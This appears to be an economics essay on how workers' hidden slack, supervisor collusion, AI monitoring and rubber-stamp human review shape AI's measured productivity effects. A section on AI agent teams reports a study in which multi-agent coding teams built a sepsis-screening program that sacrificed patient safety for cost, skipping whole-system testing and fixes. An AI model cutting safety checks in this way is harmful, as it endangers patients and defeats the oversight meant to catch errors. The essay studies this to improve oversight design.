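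Nvidia sells AI chips, and Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet rent out the computers that run AI models, so part of what other companies spend on AI becomes revenue for the seven. Their success therefore doesn't show that they use AI better than other firms. In the firm of 100 people, the extra output added about $800 of value per worker. If the firm pays $50 a month for each worker's AI subscription, the supplier gets $600 of that $800 over a year, which leaves about $200 for the workers and owners to divide.

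A modest gain would also be too small to see in the profit margins of the other 493 companies. American finance chiefs' answers implied a gain of 0.6% for 2025. If payroll is 30% of a company's revenue, cutting payroll by that much would raise its margin by less than 0.2 percentage points. A 5% cut would raise it by 1.5 points, which would be visible if most companies had made such a cut and kept the savings.

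Even a large productivity gain could leave margins flat if workers kept the time they saved or customers got lower prices. The table shows a service firm whose staff can produce 10% more with AI and whose costs stay at $90,000 per worker.

| What happens | Units per worker | Price per unit | Revenue per worker | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | $100 | $100,000 | 10% |
| Workers keep the saved time | 1,000 | $100 | $100,000 | 10% |
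| Rivals force the price down | 1,100 | $90.91 | $100,000 | 10% |
| The firm keeps the whole gain | 1,100 | $100 | $110,000 | 18.2% |

A firm's margin and revenue per worker are the same whether the time AI saves turns into slack, the gain goes to customers through lower prices, or AI saves no time at all. Adjusting revenue for general inflation doesn't distinguish slack from falling prices, because an economy-wide price index barely moves when one industry's prices fall by 9%.

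If competition is passing gains to customers, prices should fall in the industries that use AI most, relative to similar industries that use it little, and units sold per worker should rise. If staff are keeping the time, neither should change. This is easiest to test with a standard service that has a published price, such as a simple tax return or a routine property sale, because a tax return this year is much the same product as one three years ago.

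## Whether AI in oversight roles reduces slack, and who would adopt it

A firm whose staff keep the time AI saves can have the same accounts as a firm where AI has saved none. To tell these firms apart, an owner has to know how staff spend their time, and she usually employs supervisors to find out. AI could do part of the supervisors' job. People also increasingly have to supervise AI, and they may skip that work as easily as any other.

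### Why supervisors cover for their teams

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (working paper 1985, published 1986) added a third level to the principal–agent problem. An owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sees something the owner can't, such as how many parts in a sample are faulty, and reports it to her. If the owner could also see every reward that passed between the supervisor and the worker, she could simply pay the supervisor a fixed salary, which gives him no reason to lie, and base the worker's pay on his reports.

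But workers can reward a supervisor in ways the owner can't see or prove. They can avoid strikes and complaints, blame head office instead of him when something goes wrong, and make his days pleasant. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers and gave little reliable information about their shops. In Tirole's simplest case, where the owner has only the supervisor's report, hidden favours make the supervisor useless to the owner, because he and the worker do best by agreeing on whatever report pays them most.

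The claims handler who finishes her 120 claims in 30 hours has a team leader who can see that she is idle for ten hours a week. He doesn't report her, and in return she covers unpopular shifts and never disputes the rota. If those favours are worth $60 a week to him, the insurer has to pay him more than that to report her. She may respond with bigger favours, since her free time is worth $200 a week to her. The insurer could still outbid her, because the extra claims are worth $400 a week to it. But it doesn't know which teams have spare time, and a team leader paid for each report has a reason to make false ones.

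Tirole expected owners to respond by bypassing the supervisor, either inspecting the work themselves or hiring outside auditors, who don't stay long enough to build up favours. Owners can also move supervisors between teams, or give each one a fixed sum to divide as bonuses, so that he can't reward everybody by praising everybody. Or they can run the firm by impersonal rules. For example, a foreman may have no power to excuse an absence he knows was justified, because he could trade that power for favours.

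### What an AI supervisor changes

Covering a shift does not earn an employee leniency from software that reviews every claim. Software can also review far more work than people can. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reports that human reviewers typically audit less than 5% of a contact centre's calls. Suppose an employee deliberately drags out 8 of her 400 calls a month. Reviewers who listen to a random 5% of calls have about a two-thirds chance of hearing none of the eight, whereas an AI reviewer could examine all 400.

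Supervisors can also agree with workers in advance not to monitor them. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to cover such deals and showed that an owner can ignore them if supervision is cheap and likely to turn up information. AI review of recorded work fits that description fairly well. AI might even let a firm relax some of its rules, such as those on absences, because employees could not offer software a favour in return for excusing them.

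However, people still choose what the software measures, set its thresholds and settle disputed cases. If the team leader can enter 20 minutes as the normal time for a claim, he can protect the handler as well as before. The person who buys the system may also want to hide slack. A head of claims who has told the directors for years that her department is fully stretched won't want software that shows ten idle hours per handler.

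Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, showed about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain one of three two-minute videos. Managers who watched a video about AI displacing workers were less willing to adopt or promote AI than those who watched a neutral video, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three of them scored below the neutral group's average. A video about productivity gains made no difference on average, probably because most managers already believed in them.

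This fits the idea that managers will obstruct tools that threaten their departments, but doesn't show that they fear exposure. The survey questions were about AI in general, not supervision. Managers who saw the displacement video also planned to employ slightly fewer people, which would be odd if they were defending large departments. Merritt and colleagues think the managers wanted to keep things as they were.

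### On-board computers in trucks

American trucking companies went through a similar change in the late 1980s and 1990s, when they began installing on-board computers. The simpler devices, called trip recorders, logged speed, hard braking and when the engine was on. A dispatcher could read the log when the driver returned and see whether he had taken unauthorized breaks. More advanced devices also transmitted the truck's location and let the dispatcher send the driver new instructions on the road. Both could reduce drivers' slack, and the advanced devices could also help dispatchers find loads for half-empty trucks.

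Hubbard (2003), in *Information, Decisions, and Productivity*, used truck-level data from the US Census Bureau to separate the effect of better driver incentives from that of better dispatching. In 1997, trucks with the advanced devices drove 13% more loaded miles in each period on the road than trucks without computers. Hubbard attributed the gain to better dispatching and found little evidence that better driver incentives contributed. About three quarters of the gain was on long trips with ordinary trailers, where finding a return load is hardest. He estimated the industry-wide gain at 3.3%, or about $16 billion a year. The gain per truck was larger in 1997 than in 1992, so firms seem to have needed time to learn to use the devices.

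The result gives reason to doubt that AI supervision will pay for itself by catching idle staff. But many long-haul drivers are paid by the mile, so they may have had little slack to lose, unlike salaried analysts. If monitored drivers slowed down, any savings on fuel and repairs also wouldn't show up in loaded miles.

The devices also changed who did the work. Baker and Hubbard (2002), in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, found that the monitoring features led shippers to carry more goods in their own trucks, presumably because they could now check on their own drivers. The dispatching features moved work to carriers that combine loads from many customers. If AI has similar effects, a firm that can monitor remote clerks may stop outsourcing clerical work, while a firm that mainly needs better scheduling may outsource more. Some of the change in a firm's productivity would then come from a change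 in which work it does itself.

### How people respond to AI monitoring

Recent experiments that tested monitoring directly, as Jiang and colleagues could not, also give little support to the idea that monitoring alone raises output. Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, randomly assigned digital surveillance to online workers and found no significant average effect on performance. Output fell when the employer introduced or removed surveillance without explaining the decision in terms of the workers' past performance.

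In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 images, with a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. Half the participants knew that ChatGPT would grade their captions, and half knew that a graduate student would.

| | Human evaluator | AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Average caption length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
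| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Use of outside tools (approximate) | 10% | 20% |
| Cost of grading all the captions | $6,480 | $11.67 |

People wrote more in less time for the AI, but at a given length their captions were worse by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, whether people or AI graded them. A firm that counted captions or words would see an improvement. The experiment was in November 2024, and a current model may reward length less, but the saving on grading is large enough to tempt a firm to accept somewhat worse work.

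AI monitoring may also lead some staff to quit. HR Dive, a trade publication, describes Cornell research in which people under AI monitoring felt they had lost autonomy and came up with fewer ideas in a brainstorming session. People who expected the AI to give them feedback that would help them improve didn't report losing autonomy and were no more inclined to quit. In *Let Me Check on You*, Nikolova asked 2,172 Dutch adults to rate hypothetical jobs that differed only in how the employer monitored safety. Respondents expected less satisfaction and meaning from jobs where AI did the monitoring, even alongside a human supervisor.

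These studies measured what people said they would feel or do, not whether anyone resigned. But even a small rise in resignations could cancel the gain from monitoring. Suppose monitoring recovers two idle hours a week, worth about $3,000 a year, from an employee who earns $60,000. If replacing her costs $50,000, roughly a year of a new hire's pay, the gain disappears if six more employees in every hundred resign each year because of monitoring.

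### Fewer managers, wider teams

Owners can also employ fewer supervisors. Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, used the online résumés of 7 million employees to map the hierarchies of more than 3,100 listed American firms, which had ten layers on average. They found that firms flattened their hierarchies after adopting AI, and that firms facing stronger product competition were flatter. In a survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry, about 41% of employees said their company had cut management layers in the previous year (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*).

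Removing a layer of management takes out managers who might cover for their teams or ask for reports nobody needs. But not every layer is slack. In Ewens and Giroud's data, firms with more layers had higher administrative costs but also better operating performance. Removing a layer may also leave the remaining managers less time to check work. Fortune (2026) cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 75% of human resources leaders said managers were already overwhelmed.

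Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models how many more people a manager could oversee with AI. AI can reduce the time she spends on routine oversight of each employee, but she must still make the decisions that are hard to reverse. If each employee takes 10% of her week, 8% for routine oversight and 2% for these decisions, she can manage ten people. If AI removes three quarters of the routine work, each employee takes 4% and she can manage 25. If AI removes all of it, each takes 2% and she can manage at most 50. Farach, who works at Microsoft, assumed this minimum time per employee and did not measure it.

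Teams may have to shrink before they grow. In the model from *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), some uses of early AI lead junior staff to pass more problems up to experts, so each expert can support fewer people. Firms that cut layers too early then run short of people to handle exceptions and check quality.

### Workers whose records train the AI

The records that let an employer supervise staff can also train AI to do their jobs. Companies that build customer service assistants often ask clients for recordings of their best performers. Cullen and colleagues cite the 2024 OECD survey of American firms, in which about 90% monitored workers in some way and 75% collected data through monitoring. Of the firms that collected data, 90% gave workers no way to opt out.

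Workers still have knowledge they could withhold. More than 80% of those Cullen and colleagues surveyed said they had expertise, in areas such as dealing with clients, that their firm's documents and training didn't cover. In a later version of the experiment, described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, the researchers offered 971 people $10 for their past survey answers. Of those who had learned that AI can be trained on workers' data, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. Workers may therefore cooperate less with an AI supervisor that records everything than with a human one who remembers little.

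Cullen and colleagues found that 70% of the workers they asked wanted the right to sell their own work data. In their model, that right ends the secrecy but may leave workers poorer. Suppose two handlers know the same tricks, and an AI system trained on either one's records would earn the insurer $40,000. A second set of records would add nothing, so neither handler can charge much. If they bargain together and can withhold both sets, the insurer could lose the whole $40,000, and with equal bargaining power the handlers would get $20,000. The model leaves out disagreements among the workers, which could be serious if one handler knows far more than the rest.

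European Union law will also limit how employers use AI to supervise workers. The AI Act classes AI as high-risk if employers use it to monitor or evaluate workers, to allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or traits, or to decide on promotion and dismissal. Employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system, keep its logs, and appoint people with the training and authority to oversee it. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

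### A reviewer who approves without reading

Appointing an overseer helps only if that person checks the work. Suppose an AI model drafts contracts, 4% of which contain an error that costs the firm $500. A reviewer can find any error by checking the draft, which costs her $12 of effort. The average loss from an unchecked draft is $20 (4% × $500), so a check is worth $8 more than it costs. But the firm can trace only 30% of missed errors to the reviewer, and it fines her $200 for each one. Approving a draft without reading it saves her $12 of effort and exposes her to an expected fine of only $2.40 (4% × 30% × $200), so she approves every draft unread.

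If she values her time at $20 an hour, each check takes 36 minutes. By skipping the checks on 50 drafts a week, she gains 30 hours of on-the-job leisure, and the firm loses $1,000 to errors. The firm's records still show that a person reviewed every draft.

| Change | Expected fine for approving unread | Cost of a check | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.40 | $12 | No |
| Firm traces every error | $8.00 | $12 | No |
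| Fine rises to $1,100 | $13.20 | $12 | Yes |
| Firm plants errors in 5% of drafts | $12.28 | $12 | Yes |
| Software marks doubtful passages | $2.40 | $2 | Yes |

Planted errors work because the firm knows where they are and can tell whenever the reviewer misses one. Few employers could impose a $1,100 fine. Marking the doubtful passages is the kindest solution, but the reviewer may then read only those passages and miss any errors the software didn't mark.

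Better AI makes the problem worse at first. If the error rate falls from 4% to 3%, the firm still wants every draft checked, since errors would cost an average of $15 per draft, but the reviewer's expected fine falls to $1.80. Checking every draft costs more than the errors do only once the error rate drops below 2.4%.

In a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with the help of AI. Recruiters with more accurate AI spent less time and effort on the applications, followed its recommendations more readily and judged applicants less accurately than those with weaker AI. Firms will struggle to measure how common this is in ordinary work, because a careless approval leaves the same record as a careful one. The time between opening and approving a draft gives some indication of how carefully it was reviewed, but reviewers could learn to leave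 documents open.

### When everyone relies on the same tool

A fine or the threat of dismissal may also fail when too many people skip the same check. *Coordinated Shirking in Technology Adoption* (Tenev, 2025) models workers who can test a new tool before using it. Testing takes effort that their manager can't see. She can replace people whose work fails, but each replacement costs more than the last. Workers know that replacing a large group would be too expensive, so once enough of them use the same tool, nobody tests it.

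Suppose 100 workers each produce 100 units a month. A new tool raises a user's output to 120 if it is sound, which is 90% likely, and cuts it to zero if it is flawed. A test gives the right answer 90% of the time. On average, someone who tests the tool and follows the result produces 115.2 units, and someone who uses it untested produces 108. Suppose the manager can credibly threaten up to 30 people. If the tool suits 30 workers, they all test it and the firm produces 10,456 units. If it suits 40, they all use it untested and the firm produces only 10,320 units, even though the tool is useful to more workers.

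In the model, even a worker who discovers that the tool is flawed keeps using it, because he is paid more for using it and is less likely to be punished if others use it too. Tenev sees the same pattern before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks kept pricing mortgage securities with a formula that many of their staff distrusted. He suggests tying pay to results that take time to appear, or naming in advance who will be punished. If the firm always dismisses the most senior person in a group that fails, that person will test the tool. The next most senior person then becomes the most senior of those who haven't tested it, so he will test it too, and so on down the group.

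Tenev's argument is theoretical, and he doesn't measure how often workers behave this way. Software also allows a solution that takes less effort than the one in his model, because one person can test a tool and tell everyone the result before they start using it. But a test of the tool's general performance can't show whether it has invented a clause in today's contract, so each reviewer still has to read her own drafts.

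### Teams of AI agents

Having AI check AI may not let a firm avoid these problems. Software gets no leisure from skipping a check, but Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that checks can still lapse. They compared single AI agents with teams made up of a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Anthropic model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

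Teams of agents tended to sacrifice safety for cost. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with the weaker Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a firm can't predict a team's behavior from how capable its model is.

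To find out why, the researchers had another AI model read the transcripts. Coders in a team mostly kept to their own part. They were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Across the models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for a single agent than for a team. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to 4 points, which could be due to chance. This explanation held up less well for the news task.

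Having agents review one another's code didn't reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only some models. The most effective approach was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with the power to change anyone's code, and to have the project manager write down the safety requirements first. Together, these raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points. When agents wrote consulting proposals, an ethics lead outside the chain of command had a similar effect with the one model that showed a clear gap.

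The study covers only Anthropic's models, and the teams' programs were also cheaper to run, so a firm that cared only about cost might prefer them. Even so, it shows that a check can lapse without anyone gaining free time. Fines and planted errors are aimed at reviewers who would rather not read, and they do less for a team in which everyone works hard on their own part but nobody has the job of reviewing the whole.

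### Where AI oversight will arrive early, and where people will resist it

AI supervision will probably spread first in work that already leaves records in standard units, such as calls, claims and deliveries. Firms doing this work have little to install, and the alternative is human auditors who check only a few calls in a hundred. It should also spread where the buyer has no ties to the people being watched. A company that pays an outside call centre by the hour gains from seeing how the contractor's staff spend their time, and has no obligations to their team leaders. A new chief executive or the acquirer of a failing firm is in a similar position. Firms under strong competitive pressure have more reason to override managers who object.

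Workers will resist the system less if it also helps them, as dispatching software helped drivers who would otherwise have returned empty and unpaid. Using it for coaching before discipline would also reduce resistance, but a firm that promises this and later breaks its promise will teach its staff to hide their methods.

Resistance to AI supervision should be strongest in head offices and professional work, where output is hard to count, staff can often find another job, and the managers who would choose the system have slack of their own. Managers also tend to buy software that monitors the people below them. A head of claims may log how long her handlers take, but she is unlikely to install a system that shows how many of her own reports go unread. AI supervision is therefore likely to cut clerks' on-the-job leisure well before it cuts the internal work that managers create. European employers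 also have to plan for the duties that begin in December 2027, and public bodies have no owner who would profit from exposing spare time.

Firms will quickly adopt human sign-off on AI's work, because an approval button is easy to add and satisfies anyone who asks whether a person was involved. They will be slower to test reviewers with planted errors or to trace mistakes, since a low catch rate would embarrass managers who reported that their staff check everything. Banks and insurers may do this first, because their errors soon cause losses that somebody has to explain, and because regulators can ask to see the catch rate.

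## How slack changes forecasts of economic transformation

Most forecasts of AI's economic effect start from the tasks it can speed up. If managers are slow to look for the time this saves, as many in head offices and professional work probably will be, the gain will reach national output later than it reaches the people using the tools. An economist can allow for this with the multiplication that approximated the 0.8% gain at the firm of 100 people:

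measured gain ≈ saved time × pass-through share

For a whole country, surveys give a rough value for saved time, but nobody has measured the pass-through share.

### The hours Americans say AI saves

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, estimate the share of all American working hours that generative AI saves. Their estimate was 1.4% in the last quarter of 2024, 1.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, the latest they have published. They survey a national sample of people aged 18 to 64. The survey asks those who used generative AI for their job in the previous week to imagine the same week without it, and "How many additional hours of work would you have needed" to get the same amount done. Someone who worked 40 hours and would have needed two more has saved 5%. Everyone who didn't use AI counts as having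 saved nothing.

The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) estimates the productivity gain from the time workers saved with AI. In a November 2024 survey, AI users had saved an average of 5.4% of their hours, or 1.4% across all workers. Putting people's hours, wages and time savings into a standard model of the economy gave a productivity gain of 1.1%. The gain is smaller than 1.4%, probably because 1% more labour with the same offices and equipment yields less than 1% more output. The same ratio would turn the 2.2% time saving of mid-2026 into a gain of about 1.7%.

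That gain is only potential. In the same article, the economists warned that workers who finish sooner without their employer's knowledge may spend the saved time on leisure at work. Only 5.4% of firms had formally adopted generative AI by February 2024, so most use was informal.

The survey question asks how many additional hours workers would have needed without AI, and this wording hides another kind of slack. Suppose an analyst used to write one report a week, in four hours, and with AI she writes three, in an hour each. The three reports would have taken her twelve hours without AI, so she answers that she would have needed nine additional hours, even though she has freed only one hour of her old week. If customers buy the two extra reports, nine hours is a fair measure of what AI has added. If her manager ordered them and nobody reads them, the survey has counted unnecessary work as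 saved time.

The survey may also miss large savings, since its top bracket is "more than 4" hours. The JetBrains engineers who said coding agents saved them ten hours a week would fall in the same bracket as someone who saved five.

By people's own estimates, better AI has not made each hour of use save more time. According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of working hours in which people use AI rose from 4.1% in 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. Dividing the time saved by the time spent using AI gives about 20 minutes saved per hour of use at both dates, so the rise in saved time comes almost entirely from people using AI for more of their work. The models improved enormously over that period, but people may have moved on to harder tasks, newer users may get less out of the tools, or respondents may not judge the saving very carefully.

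### What the official figures can show

US output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), up from 1.4% in the second (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Growth from the same quarter a year earlier was steadier, at 2.2% in the second quarter and, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2.1% in the third.

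AI's contribution would be hard to detect in figures that vary this much. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, reported time savings rose by less than 0.4 percentage points. If firms had turned all the newly saved time into output, AI would account for about a sixth of the year's productivity growth. At a pass-through share of 0.3, it would account for 0.1 of the 2.2 percentage points of growth. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* made a similar calculation in early 2026 and estimated a contribution of 0.25 to 0.5 points. It called this estimate "almost certainly too generous" because it assumes that people use all the saved time productively.

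Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, describes the signs of higher productivity from AI as "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). He finds a much clearer effect on demand. In his simulation with the Federal Reserve's economic model, building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, and by about 0.6% when he adds the stock market boom that came with it. The effect is small compared with the spending because companies import about three quarters of what they buy. The simulation leaves out any productivity gain. GDP growth from AI spending is therefore not evidence that offices elsewhere have started using their spare hours, although the extra demand may give some of them a reason to.

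In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on productivity is still small and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), also at the Federal Reserve, compare industries by their exposure to AI. Productivity seems to grow faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and professional services, but the trends have been fairly steady over the years. They suggest watching whether the gap between more and less exposed industries widens. Slack could prevent that, because staff in the most exposed industries have the most saved time to keep.

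The evidence on the other side is thinner. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas (2026) now sees signs of AI gains, having changed his mind in March after a large upward revision to the official data. A St. Louis Fed study, described in SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*, found that industries reporting one percentage point more saved time had productivity growth 2.7 points further above their pre-pandemic trend. Saved time alone can't explain that difference, because saving 1% of working hours can raise output per hour by only about 1%, even with no slack. Some other feature of industries that use a lot of AI must account for most of it. The correlation was 0.32, so saved time accounts statistically for only about a tenth of the variation between industries.

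*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports Furman's guess that AI has added about 0.5% to American productivity in total since 2019. Dividing that by the 2.2% of hours saved gives a pass-through share of a little over 0.2, or 0.3 if the potential gain is only 1.7%. The survey of finance chiefs by Baslandze and colleagues points to a higher share. The chiefs' answers about revenue and staffing implied a productivity gain of 0.6% in 2025, and reported time savings rose by 0.6 points that year. Taken literally, this means firms passed on everything, but much of the gain may have come from better products instead of saved time. A share of 0.3 is a reasonable assumption for worked examples, but not a firm estimate.

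### How slack moves growth from one year to another

If AI saves 2.2% of work hours and 30% of the saved time becomes measured output, it has raised measured productivity by about 0.7%. The table starts from that gain and shows how much AI would add to growth over the next three years.

| Saved time after three years | Pass-through share by then | Measured gain by then | Added to growth each year |
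|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.3 | 1.8% | 0.4 points |
| 6% | 0.8 | 4.8% | 1.4 points |
| 6% | 0.1 | 0.6% | None |
| 2.2% | 0.8 | 1.8% | 0.4 points |
| 3.7% | 0.3 | 1.1% | 0.15 points |

If workers and managers use up most of the new savings, so that the share passed on falls to 0.1, the time AI saves can nearly triple without affecting growth. If firms instead pass on 0.8, American productivity growth could rise from about 2% a year to around 3.5%, faster than during the internet boom.

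AI would add the same 0.4 points a year to productivity if it saved much more time and firms turned the usual fraction of that time into output, or if it saved no more time but firms started using the hours it already saves. Productivity figures would look the same in both cases, but the survey could show which was happening, because saved time would rise steeply in the first case and stay flat in the second.

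Time savings would have to grow faster than the survey has found so far to reach 6% of hours within three years. They have grown by about half a percentage point a year, and at that pace they would reach 3.7%. If they instead keep growing proportionally, by about a third a year, they would reach 5.1%. Some occupations are well ahead of the average. Bick and colleagues estimate that savings in business and financial jobs rose from 1.5% of hours in the first quarter of 2025 to 3.2% in the first quarter of 2026.

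Slack can lower growth now and raise it later, but the later rise is temporary because the pass-through share, the fraction of saved time that becomes extra output, can't exceed 1. Suppose saved time reaches 6% of work hours and the share reaches 0.8 after three years, and both then stay constant. Output per hour remains 4.8% higher than without AI, but AI adds nothing to growth in the fourth year. A forecaster who saw AI add 1.4 points a year to growth for three years and extended that trend would expect a gain of about 15% after ten years, about three times the actual gain.

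The same arithmetic limits the gains that slack could be hiding today. If the survey is right and firms turned every hour AI now saves into extra output, American productivity would rise by another 1.5%, which is less than it normally rises in a year.

Released time could have a longer effect if it goes to research, because new ideas keep raising output after the people who had them move on to other work. But a one-off increase in research hours produces only a one-off increase in the flow of ideas. In many growth models, ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so the boost to growth fades.

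### How the main forecasts treat firms

One of the lowest forecasts comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the gain to the whole economy is the fraction of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. Acemoglu expected AI to affect about 4.6% of tasks over ten years and to cut their cost by about 14.4%, which gives a rise in total factor productivity of 0.66% over the whole decade.

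The theorem assumes that firms already use their resources efficiently, so an hour saved on one task goes to something else worth as much. This makes the pass-through share 1. Adding slack would lower his forecast further.

American workers' own reports suggest that his figures for tasks and savings were too low. They imply a potential gain of 1.7% already, more than twice his total for the decade, though people tend to overstate how much time AI saves them. Yet with a pass-through share of 0.3, the measured gain would be about 0.5% to 0.7%, close to his forecast. The official figures could therefore seem to confirm the forecast even if AI had saved far more time than he assumed, and anyone who relied on the match would underestimate the gains that came when firms began to use the spare hours.

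Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, expects AI to become far more important eventually but to be slow to raise growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that an economy is like a chain of tasks in which the weak links hold back the rest. Computers invert matrices quickly, for example, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. If the economy needs software and everything else in fixed proportions, making software free and unlimited would raise output by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%, because the other 98% of the work would still have to be done by the old methods.

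Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti first measured how much automation had contributed to growth since the 1950s and found it was about half, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). They then simulated future automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their result that output would be 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps becoming detectable after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30%, because he thinks automation will come earlier.

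Slack greatly affects the slow scenario but barely changes the fast one. If AI saved 6% of working hours and firms passed on 30% of that saving, the remaining 70%, hidden and absorbed by slack, would be worth 4.2% of output. That equals AI's entire contribution to output by 2040 in the slow simulation. An economy growing by 13% a year would add that much output in about four months.

The effect of slack on output also depends on whose time becomes slack. Programmers waiting for others to decide what to build can be idle without reducing output, but when the people making those decisions keep the time AI saves them, everybody downstream waits as long as before. Jones expects scarce people at the weak links to earn high returns. These people are also hard to replace, and workers seem to protect their time better when employers compete for them, so they may be best able to take part of the return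 as an easier week. The pass-through share could then be lowest at the steps that limit output, though this is a conjecture and no survey has covered it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on organizations. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates their essay comparing AI to earlier general technologies such as electricity, whose effects took decades because people and institutions adapt slowly. The Economist also uses the example of electricity. Factories gained little when they replaced steam engines with electric motors, and the big gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned the floor plans.

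Slack is one reason firms adapt slowly, so it supports the forecast in "AI as Normal Technology" for the next few years. It fits less well with a gradual rise after that. Redesigning a firm's work takes years, but a firm whose staff already have spare hours can use them as soon as someone finds them. An economy with a lot of hidden time could therefore have years of disappointing productivity figures followed by a short, sharp improvement, as happened in the iron ore mines near the Great Lakes. AI would still be a normal technology by the paper's standard, but it would not look like one during the sharp improvement.

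Models of very fast growth also leave out slack. The best known is GATE, which the research group Epoch AI published in 2025. It links investment in computing power to the share of tasks that AI can do, and feeds the extra output back into more computing power and research. It includes the cost of adjusting to rapid investment, but does not account for managers who order useless reports or workers who have a reason to hide their productivity gains.

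Slack could slow this feedback. A firm that gets only a third of the value of the time AI saves should be willing to pay less for it, so AI companies would earn less and build fewer data centres. So far, AI companies' revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected. Some of that revenue may even come from workers paying for slack. An office worker who values a free hour at $20 would gladly spend $20 of her own money each month on a chatbot that saves her two hours a week, whether or not her employer gains anything.

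### Firms with few employees

People who expect fast growth can reasonably argue that a firm that gives most of its work to AI agents has few employees who could hide productivity gains. If an older firm spends $70 of every $100 on staff who are idle for a fifth of their paid time, it wastes $14. An automated firm that spends $10 of every $100 on staff wastes $2 at the same rate. As automated firms take over more of the economy, the pass-through share should rise without anyone persuading employees to reveal the time they save, though this would take many years if it happened only through the growth of new firms.

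Firms can also waste money on computing, as JetBrains probably did. If the automated firm spends $60 on AI agents and a fifth of their work is useless, it wastes another $12, which brings its total waste level with the older firm's. This waste should be easier to remove. Agents don't hide slack to protect free time or avoid higher targets, so the owner can run the same job on half the budget and compare the results. Few firms seem to do this yet, and some have rewarded staff for using more tokens.

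The few remaining employees also matter more. If one employee approves the work of fifty agents and stops reading it, the firm loses almost nothing in wages for her idle hours, but the agents' errors reach customers.

AI companies' own figures should be the best test of the reply, since these companies use their tools heavily and employ few people for their size. But they mostly publish how much of their code AI writes and how much faster their staff finish tasks. These figures measure steps in making a product, and even a large increase in code is weak evidence of what customers got from it.

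Revenue is more relevant, and it has grown very quickly. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year. This shows that customers want AI, but a firm with such a popular product could still waste much of its employees' time. Sales figures also don't subtract what the companies pay others for computing. Carollo and colleagues note that the makers of AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's gross output, a measure that includes those purchases. Testing the reply would require data on value added per hour worked for a service that AI companies and ordinary firms both provide, such as answering customers' billing questions, and neither group publishes that.

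### Forecasts that were too slow

The revenue figure comes from the writer Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year in revenue only by the end of 2026. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. Nearly everyone was too cautious except the leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic.

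Forecasts about the economy were more accurate. Todd and most of the others had expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Someone relying only on the mathematics scores would have expected a much larger effect.

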